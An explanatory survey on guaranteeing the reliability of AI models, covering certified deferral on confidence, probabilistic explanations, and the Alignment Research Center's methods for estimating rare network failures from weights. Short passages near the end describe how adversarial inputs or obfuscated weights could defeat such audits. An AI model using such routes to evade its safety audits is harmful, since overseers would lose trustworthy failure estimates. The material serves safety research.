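*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how error rates can exceed their target when the distribution of questions shifts. Its method lets a model answer only when the model's stated confidence is above a threshold, with a target error rate of at most 20%. On school science questions, the method certified a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer 99.8% of the questions, and 8.1% of its answers in the test were wrong. But when thresholds chosen on the science questions were applied to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter version was wrong 30.8% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 49.6% of the time.

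### Explanations that allow exceptions

A probabilistic explanation fixes enough features to make a prediction likely instead of certain:

Pr(f(x) = f(v), given that xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S) ≥ δ

Marques-Silva describes abductive explanations as the deterministic case of this definition. He says the main difficulty is that adding a feature to a set that meets the condition can produce a set that doesn't.

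The voting forest from earlier, which approves a loan when income is above 50 and debt is at most 40, shows how this happens. Suppose half of applicants meet each condition, independently, and the forest refuses someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 45. With nothing fixed, the probability of refusal is 75%. Fixing income lowers it to 50%, and fixing debt as well raises it to 100%. If δ is 70%, the empty set and the full set qualify, but {income} doesn't.

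This can make the deletion algorithm keep features it doesn't need. If it frees debt first, the probability falls to 50%, so it fixes debt again. It then frees income successfully and returns {debt}, although by now it could free debt too. A second pass would correct this mistake, but repeated passes don't always help. For example, suppose an alarm stays silent when two sensors agree, and each sensor independently reads 1 a tenth of the time. When both read 1, fixing both readings guarantees silence. Fixing one leaves a 10% chance of silence, but fixing neither leaves 82%. If δ is 80%, the algorithm can't free either reading alone, even though freeing both together would work. To be sure of finding such cases, a program may have to try groups of features, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features. Each trial is also harder, because the program has to measure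 how many inputs keep the prediction instead of searching for one that changes it.

Explanations can be much shorter if they only have to hold with high probability. Suppose a model takes a majority vote of 21 yes-no features and all of them are "yes". An abductive explanation needs 11 features, but seven are enough for 95% certainty if the rest are treated as fair coin flips. With 201 features, the numbers are 101 and about 22. Anchors' rules for the German credit data are similarly short, at about a quarter of the length of the exact explanations.

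A smaller set of features may not explain the decision. In the loan example, the empty set qualifies only because the forest rejects most applicants. The guarantee can also fail if the distribution changes. If each sensor read 1 half the time, fixing neither would leave only a 50% chance of silence. Nor does the guarantee protect against an adversary, who can choose one of the exceptions.

### Estimates from the weights

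The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate how often a network fails by analysing its weights. Its basic tool is the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds one time in a million and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the probability of a catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

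Such an estimate isn't a proof, because its error on a particular network has no guaranteed limit. It also differs from sampling, because it doesn't assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis estimates that a network's average output is 0, and the network then returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Sampling would suggest an average of 1. The Center's kind of estimator would return 100/2ⁿ unless someone supplied an explanation of the pattern.

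In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a given token the model's top choice, for tokens where that probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these events even once. They established the true probabilities with more than four billion runs.

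The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, samples them more often and gives them less weight to compensate. If a method makes an input 10,000 times as common, it counts each occurrence as 1/10,000. The alternative based on independence split each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real vectors into more than four billion artificial ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the independence method because importance sampling depends on finding an input that triggers the event. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, finding such an input would be infeasible, but treating the output as random would still give a good estimate.

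Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x². In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that the recombination method overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens, while importance sampling often returns zero for them. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a probability of one in a million. This method was less biased, but it still relies on a simplified model of the activations and sometimes seriously underestimated probabilities. For a safety audit, they suggest that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable.

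In 2025, the Center proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has a short explanation that would allow an estimator of this kind to do at least as well as sampling in the same time. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for wide, fully connected networks with random weights. Their method starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the means, variances, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer in turn. In the simplest case, if a neuron's weighted sum follows the standard normal curve, we can calculate the average output of its ReLU without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

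On networks 256 neurons wide, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when they had four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events, near one in 570,000, with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,700 samples.

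Trained networks are harder because training creates relationships that a method for random weights doesn't account for. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the result as part of the "base case" of a longer argument. By late 2025, the Center had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer was trained, but had not solved the problem.

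A shift in the input distribution changes the probability of failure, but a very low probability can remain low. If a failure has a true probability of 10⁻¹² and the new distribution makes no input more than a million times as likely, the probability stays at or below 10⁻⁶. A statistical bound of 0.3% rises to 90% if inputs can become 300 times as likely, which makes it almost useless. A low failure probability doesn't protect against an attacker who can find a failing input and submit it directly.

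An adversary could also interfere with the weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, analysing the finished weights could be hopeless. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, but it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this.
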